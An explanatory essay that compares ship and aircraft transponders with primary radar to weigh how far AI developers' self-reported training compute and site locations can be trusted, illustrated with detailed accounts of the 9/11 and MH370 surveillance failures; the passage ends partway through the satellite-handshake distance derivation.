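# Ship and aircraft transponders as evidence on how far to trust AI developers' reports of training compute and location

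## How transponders, radar and compute reports work

Air traffic controllers and coast guards track most airliners and large ships through transponders, which are radio devices that the vehicles carry. A transponder sends out the vehicle's identity and other data, such as altitude or position, and a receiver turns the signal into a labelled mark on a screen. Engineers call this cooperative surveillance because it works only if the tracked party carries a working device. Noncooperative sensing uses radar echoes, satellite images or traces of heat, which can be detected without the tracked party's help.

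Companies that develop artificial intelligence also report on themselves. Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, is a rough guide to how capable the model may be. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, examines it as a stand-in for capability. Outsiders learn that amount, and often where the chips are, largely from a declaration, the developer's own statement. So ships, aircraft and AI developers all raise the question of what a recipient can conclude when a party reports on itself, through its own device or statement.

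How strongly a report supports its claim depends on what the recipient would have received if the claim were false. A radio message giving a ship's position shows that a transmitter is operating somewhere within range. It does not show that the ship is at that position, since a dishonest crew could send the same message from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a report is true after receiving it equal the odds beforehand multiplied by P(report | true) / P(report | false). If dishonest parties send the same reports as honest ones, that ratio is about 1 and the report barely changes the odds.

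Checking a report against an outside sensor changes the odds that the report is true. As an invented example, suppose that 99 reports in 100 are true, and that the sensor contradicts 90% of false reports and, by mistake, 1% of true ones. If the sensor does not contradict a report, the odds that the report is true rise from 99 to 1 to about 980 to 1 (99 × 0.99 / 0.10). The size of this increase depends on the sensor's chance of catching a false report.

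### Who supplies the identity, and who the position

A primary radar sends a short pulse of radio energy in a narrow beam and detects the echo, the small part of that energy that an aircraft reflects back. The aircraft's distance is half the pulse's round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. An echo that returns after one millisecond has travelled 300 kilometres in total, so the aircraft is 150 kilometres away.

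Primary radar shows the controller an aircraft's position but not its identity. An ordinary air traffic primary radar does not give the altitude either, according to *Draft Guidance Material on Surveillance Technology Comparison*, drawn up in 2007 by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. The advantage of primary radar is that it shows an aircraft whether or not the aircraft has a working transponder.

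However, radar can miss an aircraft, so an empty screen is evidence, but not proof, that the sky is empty. *Surveillance Systems*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, lists many reasons why this happens. Mountains and the curve of the earth hide low-flying aircraft, and heavy rain can mask whatever is behind it. A filter that removes stationary and slow-moving clutter can also remove an aircraft flying at certain speeds relative to the radar. Near a wind farm, the loss of detection can extend more than a nautical mile beyond the nearest turbine. Birds and road vehicles can also produce marks where there is no aircraft.

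In secondary radar, a ground station transmits pulses on 1,030 megahertz and the aircraft's transponder sends back a coded reply on 1,090 megahertz. *The Mode S Beacon Radar System* (Orlando, 1989) describes the older form of the exchange, in which the station requests an identity code with two pulses 8 microseconds apart and the altitude with two pulses 21 microseconds apart. The identity code has four digits, each from 0 to 7, which allows 4,096 values. Air traffic control assigns one to the flight and the pilot enters it.

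The ground station measures the aircraft's position itself, from the antenna's direction and the delay of the reply, after subtracting the 3 microseconds that a transponder takes to respond. The standard allows that response time to vary by half a microsecond either way, which changes the measured distance by up to about 75 metres. If the pilot enters the wrong code or the altitude sensor is faulty, the controller sees the wrong code or altitude at roughly the right place. A transponder that replied late would make its aircraft look farther away. Making the aircraft look much nearer is harder, because the transponder would have to reply before the query arrived.

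A later version of the system, Mode S, gives each aircraft its own 24-bit address, one of more than 16 million, so a station can query a single aircraft at a time.

With Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft transmits without being queried. It works out its position with its own satellite-navigation receiver and broadcasts it about once a second, along with its altitude, velocity, 24-bit address and flight identification. According to the FAA, an installer programs the address when fitting the equipment, and on airliners the crew typically types in the flight identification before departure. Identity and position therefore both come from the aircraft, and the ground station only has to receive them. *Surveillance*, an article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, lists a weakness of relying on ADS-B alone, which is that it is technically possible to make a nonexistent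 aircraft appear.

The Automatic Identification System, AIS, does much the same for ships. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *How AIS Works*, the unit normally takes its position and timing from a satellite-navigation receiver on board. It then broadcasts on VHF radio in one of 2,250 time slots per minute. Each unit picks its own slots, without a shore station assigning them, and announces its next choice in advance so that newcomers can avoid a clash. The usual range at sea is about 20 nautical miles, depending mostly on antenna height, though satellites also pick up the signals.

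A ship's name and number are settings in its transponder. On Class A units, one of the two main types, a password protects these settings, but an owner who has the password can still change the ship's name. The U.S. Coast Guard's *What is AIS?* describes a service that cross-checks the names, call signs and dimensions that ships broadcast and flags discrepancies.

Secondary radar and multilateration can both locate an aircraft without relying on the position its transponder reports. In multilateration, several ground stations time the arrival of the same transmission and calculate the aircraft's position from the differences. Four stations are normally enough for a fix in three dimensions. ICAO's *MID Region Surveillance Plan* (2019), written for the Middle East, therefore classifies systems both by whether the aircraft must cooperate and by whether the position depends on the aircraft's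 own calculation.

| Method | Source of identity | Source of position | If the device is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary radar | None | Radar's own measurement | Detection still possible |
| Secondary radar | Aircraft | Ground station's measurement of the reply | No detection |
| Multilateration | Aircraft | Ground stations' timing of the signal | No detection |
| ADS-B | Aircraft | Aircraft's navigation receiver | No detection |
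| AIS | Ship | Ship's navigation receiver | No detection |

### Why an echo costs more than a reply

Primary radar is the only method in the table that works when a device isn't transmitting, and it is also the most expensive. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *The Radar Range Equation* derives the physics that partly explains the expense.

A transmitter of power Pₜ, with an antenna that concentrates the beam by a factor Gₜ, sends energy outwards over an expanding sphere. At range R the power per square metre is PₜGₜ / (4πR²). The target scatters some of this back. Its radar cross-section σ, an area in square metres, expresses how strongly it does so. The scattered energy then spreads over a second sphere on the way home, which brings in another factor of 1/(4πR²). With a receiving antenna of gain Gᵣ and a wavelength λ, the radar collects

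Pᵣ = PₜGₜGᵣλ²σ / ((4π)³R⁴).

A signal that travels only one way, from a transponder to a receiver, spreads over one sphere instead of two:

Pᵣ = PₜGₜGᵣλ² / ((4π)²R²).

A radar echo therefore weakens with the fourth power of distance, while a one-way signal weakens only with the square. Doubling the distance at which a receiver can detect the signal takes 2⁴ = 16 times the power for primary radar and 2² = 4 times for a transponder link. Secondary radar also needs a signal to travel each way, but the transponder transmits its reply with its own power, so each transmitter needs only four times the power.

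Dividing the echo formula by the one-way formula gives σ / (4πR²). With equal power and antennas, the echo from an aircraft with a cross-section of one square metre at 100 kilometres is therefore about 126 billion times weaker than the signal from a transmitter on board. Real transponders have much less power and much simpler antennas than a radar, but their replies still arrive far stronger than the echo.

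An aircraft's design also affects how far away radar can detect it, though no cockpit switch can remove the echo altogether. In the U.S. Air Force Academy's worked example, a one-megawatt radar detects an object with a radar cross-section of one square metre at 472 kilometres. Reducing the cross-section a thousandfold, as designers of stealth aircraft try to do, takes a large effort but cuts the range less than sixfold, to about 84 kilometres.

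ICAO's 2007 guidance estimates that a typical radar site draws 10 to 20 kilowatts, while an ADS-B site with duplicate equipment draws less than 200 watts. The fourth power of range doesn't account for the whole gap, because secondary radars also have heavy rotating antennas. ICAO's Middle East plan rates the purchase cost of a sensor as "very high" for primary radar, "high" for secondary radar and "very low" for ADS-B. A footnote adds that the comparison leaves out the cost of equipping aircraft, so some of the apparent saving is a cost shifted from the air traffic service to aircraft owners.

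Cheap self-reporting can lead people to stop using the sensor that would check it. From the late 1970s, many air traffic services gave up primary radar on long-distance routes. ICAO attributes this to the expense of the radar and to laws that by then required transponders in much of the airspace.

### Four failures

A cooperative system can fail because a party was never enrolled. If an aircraft or ship has no device, perhaps lawfully, the recipient never had a track that could disappear, so it has no particular reason to look for the craft. Where only secondary radar or ADS-B covers an area, controllers cannot give radar service to an aircraft without the necessary equipment.

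A party that has gone dark had a working device that stopped transmitting, either on purpose or through a fault. The recipient can see that the track ends, but not why. *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*, an article by the fleet-tracking group Global Fishing Watch, points out that AIS data often have gaps of hours or even days because satellite reception is poor or the ship is too far from a receiver on land. An analyst who treated every gap as concealment would accuse many innocent crews.

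A transponder can keep transmitting but report a false position. The operator may have arranged this, or a third party may have fed the navigation receiver false satellite signals, in which case the crew may be as badly misled as everyone else. Both are called spoofing, as is deliberately transmitting a false identity, meaning a name or number that belongs to another vehicle or to none.

A transponder can also broadcast a false identity because of an installer's mistake. The FAA warns that if two aircraft in the same area broadcast the same 24-bit address, the ADS-B network may be unable to track them correctly. Tracking continues if radar also covers the area, but without radar the controller may lose track of one or both aircraft.

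Primary radar can detect an aircraft that was never enrolled or has stopped transmitting, provided that the aircraft is in coverage and somebody is watching the echoes. It can also expose a false position if somebody compares the echo with the broadcast. It helps much less against a false identity, because an echo at the stated position fits the true name and the false one equally well. Catching a false identity usually takes a photograph, an inspection, or a record showing that the vehicle that really has that name was somewhere else at the time.

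### Cooperative does not mean voluntary

"Cooperative" describes how the technology works, and owners may have to carry a transponder whether or not they want one. In the United States, federal rules require aircraft to broadcast ADS-B in most of the busier airspace, and a pilot without the equipment must stay out or seek permission for an exception. At sea, larger ships and passenger ships of any size must carry AIS, according to *AIS transponders*, a page by the UN's International Maritime Organization. Those ships must keep it on except where international rules protect navigational information. There are exemptions, and most fishing vessels are not required to carry AIS.

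AIS was also designed for willing participants. Its purpose was to prevent collisions, and a crew that wants to avoid a collision has good reason to broadcast its true position. Monitoring came later and met opposition. In December 2004 the IMO's safety committee condemned the free publication of ships' AIS data on the web as a danger to ships and ports. Crews have less incentive to be truthful when sanctions inspectors and fisheries officers receive their broadcasts as well as nearby ships.

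Much of what AI developers disclose about compute and sites, by contrast, is optional. One exception is the European Union's AI Act, which attaches duties to models above a certain amount of training compute. But the code of practice that accompanies the Act is a voluntary way to show compliance, as the PPC Land trade-press report *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains.

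A missing report is a warning sign only where someone had a right to expect one. When a tanker that is required to transmit stops transmitting, the silence stands out because it departs from the rule, even if the cause turns out to be a broken antenna. A developer with no duty to publish a compute figure can leave it out for ordinary commercial reasons, such as keeping it from competitors.

### Training compute and what a developer can claim about it

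Developers and regulators count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of the kind that AI chips perform in enormous numbers. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. The hardware-based way to estimate the total is

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training work. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For example, 1,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation, perform about 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

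An outsider can look up only one of these four numbers, the peak speed, which the chip's manufacturer publishes. Even that depends on the precision of the arithmetic, since many chips run roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The developer supplies the number of chips, the utilisation and the duration. Because the formula multiplies the four numbers, an error in any of them changes the total in proportion. If the true utilisation had been 30%, the total would be about 0.78 × 10²⁴, and an observer outside the building could not see the difference.

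Training compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the machines. Erben and colleagues call this approach parameter-based in the abstract of their study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, and the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models cover a similar architecture-based approach in an annex on estimating compute. In the standard type of language model, every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in processing every token (a short piece of text). The usual rule of thumb for the training compute of such a model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. With 100 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens, that comes to about 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the hardware figure above.

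When the two estimates agree, an honest mistake is less likely. Their agreement is much weaker evidence against dishonesty, because both estimates are what air traffic control calls dependent. The developer supplies the inputs to both calculations and can make them match.

Two honest developers can also disagree about what to count. PPC Land reports that the total under the EU guidelines includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data and for later fine-tuning, as well as the main training run. A company could honestly publish a smaller figure that covers only its main run.

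The statement "We trained this model with 10²⁴ FLOP at our site in [place], and nothing else" contains four claims, which an outsider could test in quite different ways.

In a compute report, the location of a data centre is the closest equivalent to a ship's reported position. It is easier to check because a data centre does not move, so an inspector can visit the address. But finding a data centre there does not show whose chips are inside, or whether there are any.

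A claim about a site's capacity covers the number of chips and their peak speed. If true, it limits how much computation the site could have done in a given period. Even at 100% utilisation, which is impossible, the 1,000 chips in the example could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. A developer who declared a larger run there in that month would either be wrong or have used chips elsewhere as well. Many false declarations would fall below the limit, so this test would not catch them.

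A report of how much compute a named training run used makes two claims: how much computing was done, and that it was done for that run. Even if an outsider could count every operation in the building, the count would not show whether the chips had trained the declared model, trained a different one or answered customers' questions. Primary radar has the same limitation, because it measures where an aircraft is but does not identify it.

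The claim that no other run took place is the hardest of the four to verify, because it covers every chip the developer owns or rents, including those at undeclared sites. Confirming declared runs, however many, does not establish it. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* lists verifying undeclared runs as a challenge alongside verifying declared ones. If a site's capacity is known accurately, subtracting the declared run from it limits how much compute could have gone to other work there. For example, if those 1,000 chips could reach at most 50% utilisation, the site could have done about 1.30 × 10²⁴ FLOP of useful work in the month, and the declared run would leave at most 0.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP for anything else. That limit covers only one building with a known number of chips. No such limit can be calculated for a building that was never enrolled, because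 there is no capacity figure for it.

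## 11 September 2001: transponders off and radar returns not displayed

On the morning of 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers seized four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, near Washington. The fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back. The hijackers switched off the transponders on three of the aircraft and changed the identity code on the other. That left primary radar as the backup, since it detects aircraft without relying on their transponders.

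Radar kept detecting the aircraft, but controllers and air defenders struggled to follow them. *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, presented in June 2004 by the staff of the 9/11 Commission (the official US inquiry), reconstructs the morning almost minute by minute. The events can be read as a test of three separate conditions: a sensor has to record the aircraft, somebody has to see the record in time, and somebody with the authority to act has to learn of it and decide.

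The table gives Eastern Daylight Time. It includes Delta 1989, an airliner that officials wrongly suspected was a fifth hijacking.

| Flight | Transponder | Who could follow it afterwards | When the air defenders heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | Off at 8:21 | Boston controllers, but not the military | 8:38, nine minutes before the crash |
| United 175 | Code changed at 8:47 | New York controllers, in the last minutes | 9:03, as it crashed |
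| American 77 | Off at 8:56 | Nobody until 9:32 | 9:34, and only as a missing aircraft |
| United 93 | Off at 9:41 | Cleveland controllers | 10:07, four minutes after the crash |
| Delta 1989 | On throughout | Controllers and the military | 9:41, as a possible hijacking |

### A procedure that relied on the pilot

That morning the FAA, which ran air traffic control, had to work with the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that defended the airspace. NORAD had two fighters on alert at each of only seven sites in the United States. None of the sites was in the immediate New York or Washington area, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

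FAA guidance assumed that the pilot of a hijacked aircraft would report the hijacking by radio or by setting the transponder to 7500, the international code for a hijacking. The controller would tell a supervisor, who would notify FAA headquarters, which would ask the Pentagon for a fighter escort. If the office of the Secretary of Defense approved, NORAD would pass the order down its chain of command. The fighter would follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it.

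The 9/11 Commission staff pointed out that this procedure was based on the assumptions that the aircraft would be easy to identify, that the hijackers would not try to hide it or use it as a missile, and that there would be time for all the telephone calls.

Past hijackings had given officials some reason to think so. *The First 109 Minutes*, an official Air Force history (Jones, 2011), describes the most recent case involving both organisations, a Lufthansa flight that a hijacker diverted to New York in 1993. The pilot stayed at the controls throughout, and the hijacker surrendered after eleven and a half hours. One of the air defence officers involved recalled that it still took more than six hours to get a fighter behind the aircraft. A hijacker who wants to negotiate has little reason to hide, and planners also assumed that hijackers wouldn't know how to disable a transponder.

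The procedure therefore relied on a cooperative device to signal a hijacking, the situation in which cooperation was most likely to end. Once the hijackers had killed or disabled the pilots, nobody was left to set code 7500.

The loss of radio contact or a transponder signal did not by itself suggest a hijacking either. Controllers lost radio contact with airliners fairly often, and occasionally lost a transponder signal. The 9/11 Commission's final report explains that losing both at once was rare and alarming, but normally meant a catastrophic equipment failure or a crash. A controller would first spend five minutes or more trying to restore contact.

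Boston controllers recognised the hijacking of American 11 because they heard a hijacker on the radio, who apparently meant to address the passengers but transmitted to air traffic control instead. The centre's operations manager, Terry Biggio, later told investigators that the loss of radio contact and the transponder signal, together with the change of course, was serious enough to report. According to a note in the 9/11 Commission's final report, he doubted that his staff would have called it a hijacking without the voices.

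### American 77: recorded but not displayed

Controllers at the FAA's regional centres relied so heavily on transponders that they usually kept primary radar echoes off their screens. They could switch the echoes on when needed, and the controller handling American 77 tried to do so.

American 77 had left Dulles airport, near Washington, for Los Angeles. At 8:54 the controller at Indianapolis Center, who had fourteen other aircraft in his sector, noticed it turning off course. Two minutes later its data disappeared. He looked for a primary echo along the planned route to the west, and to the southwest, where the turn had begun, but found nothing. He called the aircraft and then the airline, without success. Nobody had told him about the hijackings elsewhere, and he concluded that the plane had suffered a massive failure and was gone.

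Investigators later found that FAA radar had tracked the aircraft from the moment the transponder went off. But for 8 minutes and 13 seconds, none of those echoes appeared on the screens at Indianapolis. The reason, according to a note in the 9/11 Commission's final report, was that the "preferred" radar for that area had no primary system, the next in order had poor primary coverage there, and the software did not let controllers display primary data from the third and fourth radars.

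The controller could not have known any of this from his screen, where an aircraft whose echo was not displayed looked the same as one that had crashed. The delay also made the aircraft harder to find. For example, an airliner flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers about 110 kilometres in 8 minutes and 13 seconds, so someone who knows only its last position has to search a circle of about 38,000 square kilometres.

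At 9:05 the aircraft's radar echo reappeared on the Indianapolis screens, east of the last known position. The aircraft stayed in the centre's airspace for about six more minutes, but nobody noticed the echo. Some controllers had stopped looking because they believed the aircraft had crashed, and the others were still looking west and southwest. The Rutgers Law Review's *6.1 FAA Awareness*, an account that draws on the Commission's work, adds that Indianapolis controllers were working with other centres to keep the projected westward route clear of traffic. At 9:08 they asked an Air Force rescue unit to look for a downed aircraft.

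Managers at Indianapolis did not tell the other controllers there to switch on their primary displays. American 77 then crossed into Washington Center's airspace. Controllers there were looking for the flight, but nobody had told them to look for primary echoes, and FAA headquarters sent no general instruction to do so.

The aircraft flew towards Washington undetected for 36 minutes. The display fault lasted less than a quarter of that time, so a software repair alone might not have been enough. But the fault probably did more damage than its length suggests, because the controller concluded from the empty screen that there was no aircraft left to find.

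At 9:21 the FAA's national Command Center told controllers at Dulles that an airliner, American Airlines Flight 77, was missing, and they began looking for primary radar returns. Controllers near airports often use these returns in ordinary work, and they handle more low-flying aircraft than the regional centres do. At 9:32 the Dulles controllers saw something moving east at high speed but couldn't tell what it was. Controllers at nearby Reagan National Airport asked the crew of an unarmed military cargo plane to look, and the pilot identified a Boeing 757. The airliner hit the Pentagon at 9:37:46.

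### Finding the right echo

Controllers at Boston had done much better with American 11. They switched on the primary display, found the echo and labelled it by hand, and so kept following the flight as it turned south towards New York. They could not read its altitude, so they asked the pilots of two nearby airliners, who estimated it at between 27,000 and 29,000 feet. Jones says the military's radar operators could measure an aircraft's altitude without a transponder signal, but most people at Boston did not know this.

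At 8:37:52, Boston telephoned the military operators at NORAD's Northeast Air Defense Sector in Rome, New York. The operators asked for the aircraft's transponder code, but Boston had only a primary target, an unlabelled radar echo. Jones describes such an echo as indistinguishable from those of the thousands of other aircraft in the sky. Without a code, the operators needed the aircraft's latitude and longitude.

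At 8:46 the sector ordered two fighters to take off from Otis, a base on Cape Cod. The officer directing them complained, "I don't know where I'm scrambling these guys to." American 11 hit the World Trade Center in the same minute. Shortly after 8:50 the operators were still searching their screens for its echo. Boston had been able to see the aircraft on radar, but the people who could send fighters had not.

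United 175 never stopped transmitting, but at 8:47 its transponder code changed twice and no longer matched the one air traffic control had assigned. The New York controller responsible for the flight was also searching for American 11 and did not notice for about four minutes. He asked the crew to return to the proper code and got no answer. Just after 9:01, controllers at another New York facility saw an aircraft they could not identify descending through about 9,500 feet. It struck the second tower two minutes later.

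Boston staff suspected that Delta 1989 had been hijacked because, like the first two hijacked aircraft, it was a Boeing 767 on a long flight out of Boston. Its transponder stayed on and its crew kept talking to controllers. The air defence sector never lost track of it, and ordered fighters from Ohio and Michigan to intercept it before learning that nobody had hijacked it. It landed safely in Cleveland. The military's best track of the morning was of this harmless flight, largely because its crew was cooperating.

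### Chasing an aircraft that had already crashed

When American 11 disappeared from the New York screens, its track ended like that of an aircraft that had dropped out of coverage. Jones reports that some controllers suspected a radar fault and some thought the plane might have landed at Kennedy airport.

At 9:21, thirty-five minutes after American 11 crashed, Boston Center told the air defence sector that the plane was still in the air and heading for Washington. The report had come from FAA headquarters, and the 9/11 Commission staff could not find its original source. The sector's operators had never found American 11's radar return, so failing to find it now was very little evidence that the report was wrong.

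The operators ordered fighters into the air from Langley, in Virginia, to put them between the supposed hijackers and the capital. The order gave a heading but no distance or target location, because there was no target. The pilots mistook a standard departure plan for newer guidance and flew east over the ocean. The fighters were about 150 miles away when American 77 struck the Pentagon. The operators had learned less than four minutes before the impact that American 77 was missing, and only by chance, during a call to ask about American 11.

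### United 93: seen, but with nobody deciding

Cleveland Center's handling of United 93 shows that primary radar could work as intended. Controllers there heard sounds of a struggle at 9:28 and a claim about a bomb at 9:32, so the controller was already watching the aircraft closely when its transponder signal disappeared at 9:41. He found it on primary radar, matched the echo with sightings from other aircraft, and followed it as it turned east and then south. The Indianapolis controller had no such warning and was working in an area with worse radar coverage.

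Despite a good track of United 93, nobody at FAA headquarters ever asked the military for help with it. Word of the hijacking had reached headquarters by 9:34. About two minutes later, Cleveland asked the Command Center whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base itself. The Command Center replied that people far above them had to make that decision. At 9:49 the Command Center raised the matter with headquarters, where an official answered that everybody had just left the room. United 93 crashed at 10:03. The air defence sector first heard of the flight at 10:07, from Cleveland.

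Some people in Washington kept tracking United 93 after it had crashed. The Secret Service was watching an FAA display that showed the flight's projected path, not its radar return. Based on such information, a military aide told Vice President Dick Cheney between 10:10 and 10:15 that the aircraft was 80 miles away, and a few minutes later that it was 60 miles away. Cheney authorised fighters to engage it both times.

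That authority reached the air defence sector at 10:31. The sector's commander did not pass it to the pilots, and other officers there withheld it because they were unsure how the pilots should proceed. The Langley pilots, by then over Washington, had orders only to identify aircraft.

NORAD officials maintained that they would have shot down United 93 if the passengers had not stopped it. The 9/11 Commission staff were "not so sure", and the timing supports their doubt. They estimated that the aircraft would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, before the shootdown order arrived. Commanders might have acted without the order, though the staff thought this unlikely.

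### Correcting the official account

NORAD officials told the Commission in May 2003 that they had learned of United 93's hijacking at 9:16 and of American 77's at 9:24. Both statements were wrong. United 93 was still flying normally at 9:16. The 9:24 entry in the sector's log listed a hijacked aircraft as N334AA, which was American 11's registration number. According to the Rutgers Law Review, investigators established this from tapes and other records obtained by subpoena. Jones reports that NORAD's commander accepted the Commission's timeline in March 2004.

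The recordings came too late to help anyone intercept an aircraft, but they let outsiders check the agencies' accounts of their own performance. The false account had made the launch from Langley look like a sensible response to a real hijacking.

Jones counts the FAA's quicker recognition of hijackings, and faster communication between the FAA and NORAD, among the government's critical accomplishments since the attacks. This assessment is general and comes from the Air Force's own history. Both improvements concern recognising a threat and telling those who can respond, the steps that took most of the time that morning.

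## Flight MH370: seen by radar and not followed up

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370, a Boeing 777 with 239 people on board, left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing at 00:42 local time on 8 March 2014. Controllers in South-East Asia lost its transponder signal early that morning. Primary radar detected the aircraft for another hour, but nobody intercepted it, and the search began in the South China Sea, on the wrong side of the Malay Peninsula. The fullest account of the night is the *Safety Investigation Report* (2018) by the Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team for MH370, an international group that Malaysia set up under ICAO's accident rules.

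### The turn back

At 01:19 the Kuala Lumpur controller told the crew to contact Ho Chi Minh City, whose controllers were about to take over the flight. The reply, "Good night Malaysian Three Seven Zero", was the crew's last recorded radio message. A minute later the aircraft passed IGARI, the named point on the route where the handover was due. The Malaysian display last showed its secondary radar position at 01:21:13. Thai and Vietnamese radars lost the signal within seconds of that time, so a fault at one ground station cannot explain the loss.

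The Kuala Lumpur controller told investigators that he did not notice the symbol disappear. He believed that MH370 was leaving his radar coverage and that its crew would be talking to Ho Chi Minh City.

Malaysian military radar showed the aircraft turn briefly right and then steadily left, back towards Malaysia. The aircraft crossed the peninsula, passed about 10 nautical miles south of Penang at 01:52 and headed north-west over the Strait of Malacca. The radar echo disappeared at 02:03, returned at 02:15 and was lost at 02:22, about 195 nautical miles from Butterworth air base.

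Civil primary radar also picked up the aircraft intermittently. Between 01:30:37 and 01:52:35, four separate echoes appeared on the Kuala Lumpur display, for a total of about 15 of the 22 minutes, whereas the first echoes of American 77 in 2001 did not reach a screen. The system gave each echo a new label, so a controller would have had to work out that all four were the same aircraft. But controllers in the region rely almost entirely on secondary radar and get little or no refresher training in primary radar, according to three industry and air traffic control sources quoted in AIN's *Malaysian Radar Spotlighted in New MH370 Report*, a 2015 article in the aviation press.

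The first officer's mobile phone provided some independent support for the radar track. A phone tower in Penang registered it at 01:52:27, four seconds before the radar record that puts the aircraft just south of the island, though the phone made no call. Investigators later flew test phones over the area to learn how low the aircraft must have been, but the telephone company's expert warned them against drawing conclusions from the results.

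### What investigators concluded about the transponder

The aircraft carried two transponders and used one at a time. Anyone in the cockpit could stop them transmitting by turning a selector to standby or by pulling circuit breakers in the overhead panel. The left transponder could run on battery power if its normal supply failed. The aircraft sent no message reporting a fault.

Investigators thought it "more likely" that someone had turned the communication systems off, interrupted their power or not used them, "whether with intent or otherwise" (report quoted in Werfelman, 2018, *'Manual Inputs'*). They could not identify any plausible failure that would explain the silence, the diversion and the later flight path together. But without the main wreckage or the flight recorders, they could not rule out a malfunction. They also could not rule out intervention by a third party.

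The investigators concluded that the change of course probably resulted from manual inputs, but they could not say who made them. Police had examined the captain's home flight simulator and found seven manually entered points that formed a route into the southern Indian Ocean. The police could not tell whether the points came from a single file, and concluded that the simulator showed nothing unusual beyond game play. The investigators therefore did not conclude that a pilot, or anyone else, deliberately switched off the transponder.

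### Why nobody intercepted the aircraft

According to the Malaysian Safety Investigation Team, the military recognised the westbound echo as MH370 from the way it moved. The military considered it "friendly" and no threat to national security, and so did not send fighters.

That air defence judgement covered whether the aircraft was hostile but not whether it was in trouble, as an airliner that has reversed course without a transponder signal might well be. Under Malaysian procedures, civil controllers were supposed to inform civil and military radar units if they believed an aircraft was lost. The investigators' chronology of the controllers' calls that night lists no such call to the military.

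It is also unclear from the published accounts whether anyone recognised MH370 at the time. AIN said the air force's radar system had failed to identify and track the airliner, and reported that searchers added an area west of the peninsula only after four days, once analysts had studied the primary radar recordings. If military operators did identify the aircraft that night, the information did not redirect the search. Otherwise, "friendly" may be a later explanation for why they did nothing.

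Negative reports from other countries are hard to interpret for the same reason. Malaysia's civil aviation chief said neighbouring states had confirmed from their radar that MH370 did not cross their airspace. When AIN asked how he could be sure, given how poorly Malaysia's own operators had performed, he declined to comment.

### Good positions, unreliable heights

The military recordings gave reasonably accurate latitudes and longitudes but much less accurate heights. The recorded heights ranged from 4,800 to 47,500 feet, and some of the changes in height and speed from one echo to the next were well beyond what the aircraft could do. Investigators could not reproduce some of the changes in a Boeing 777 simulator, even after repeated sessions.

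They attributed the problem to error inherent in the data. A radar that measures height generally calculates it from the upward angle of the echo, so a small error in the angle causes a larger error in height at long range. At 200 kilometres, for example, an error of one degree changes the calculated height by about 3.5 kilometres, or 11,500 feet. The radar measures distance by timing the echo, so an error in the angle doesn't affect it.

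The poor height data also affected the later search. An airliner's fuel use depends on its height and speed, so analysts estimating how far MH370 could have flown had to assume a constant height and speed for each part of the radar track.

### Five hours to a distress message

Controllers in Kuala Lumpur had told those in Ho Chi Minh City to expect the aircraft at IGARI at 01:22. Under an agreement between the two countries, the Vietnamese controllers should have reported a lack of contact within five minutes of that time. They first asked about MH370 at 01:39, twelve minutes late, and the controller responsible could not explain the delay.

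Malaysia's manual required action within three minutes of a missed position report, which meant by 01:25. Military radar detected the aircraft for most of the next 57 minutes. A prompt telephone call might therefore have helped identify a radar echo as the missing flight while the echo was still moving.

Instead, the controllers received false reassurance. At about 02:03 Kuala Lumpur relayed the airline's report that MH370 was in Cambodian airspace, although its planned route did not go there. At 02:37 Kuala Lumpur told Ho Chi Minh City that the aircraft was still flying and sending position reports. The airline did not explain until 03:30 that its flight tracker was showing a projection of the planned flight. A projected track had misled officials in Washington in the same way in 2001.

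The watch supervisor in Kuala Lumpur activated the rescue coordination centre at 05:30. The centre sent its first distress message at 06:32, more than five hours after the transponder signal ended. A distress phase means there is reasonable certainty that an aircraft is in grave danger. The Malaysian team calculated that Kuala Lumpur should have declared one at 02:27, four hours and five minutes before the message was sent. Even a declaration then would have come five minutes after the last radar detection, so only the earlier, more routine steps could have made use of the radar.

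### Distance from a satellite's "handshakes"

After 02:22 the only evidence of the aircraft's movements came from its satellite communications terminal, which connected through a satellite run by Inmarsat to a ground station in Perth, Australia. If the station received nothing from an aircraft for an hour, it sent a query, and the terminal automatically replied that it was still connected. The terminal also sent a request to log on whenever it restarted. Engineers call both kinds of exchange a handshake. There were seven between 02:25 and 08:19, and at 09:15 the terminal did not respond to a query.

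None of these messages gave a position. Their purpose was to keep the connection open, but the ground station recorded how long each signal took. A reply travels from the aircraft up to the satellite and down to Perth, after the query has made the same journey in reverse. If T is the total delay, k the known delay inside the equipment, L the distance from Perth to the satellite and c the speed of light, the distance d from satellite to aircraft is

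d = c(T − k)/2 − L.

All the points at that distance from the satellite form a sphere, which cuts the earth's surface in a ring. The ring's centre is the point directly below the satellite. If the satellite is rₛ from the centre of the earth and the aircraft is rₐ from it, the angle θ between them, seen from the earth's centre, follows from

cos θ = (rₛ² + rₐ² − d²) / (2rₛrₐ).

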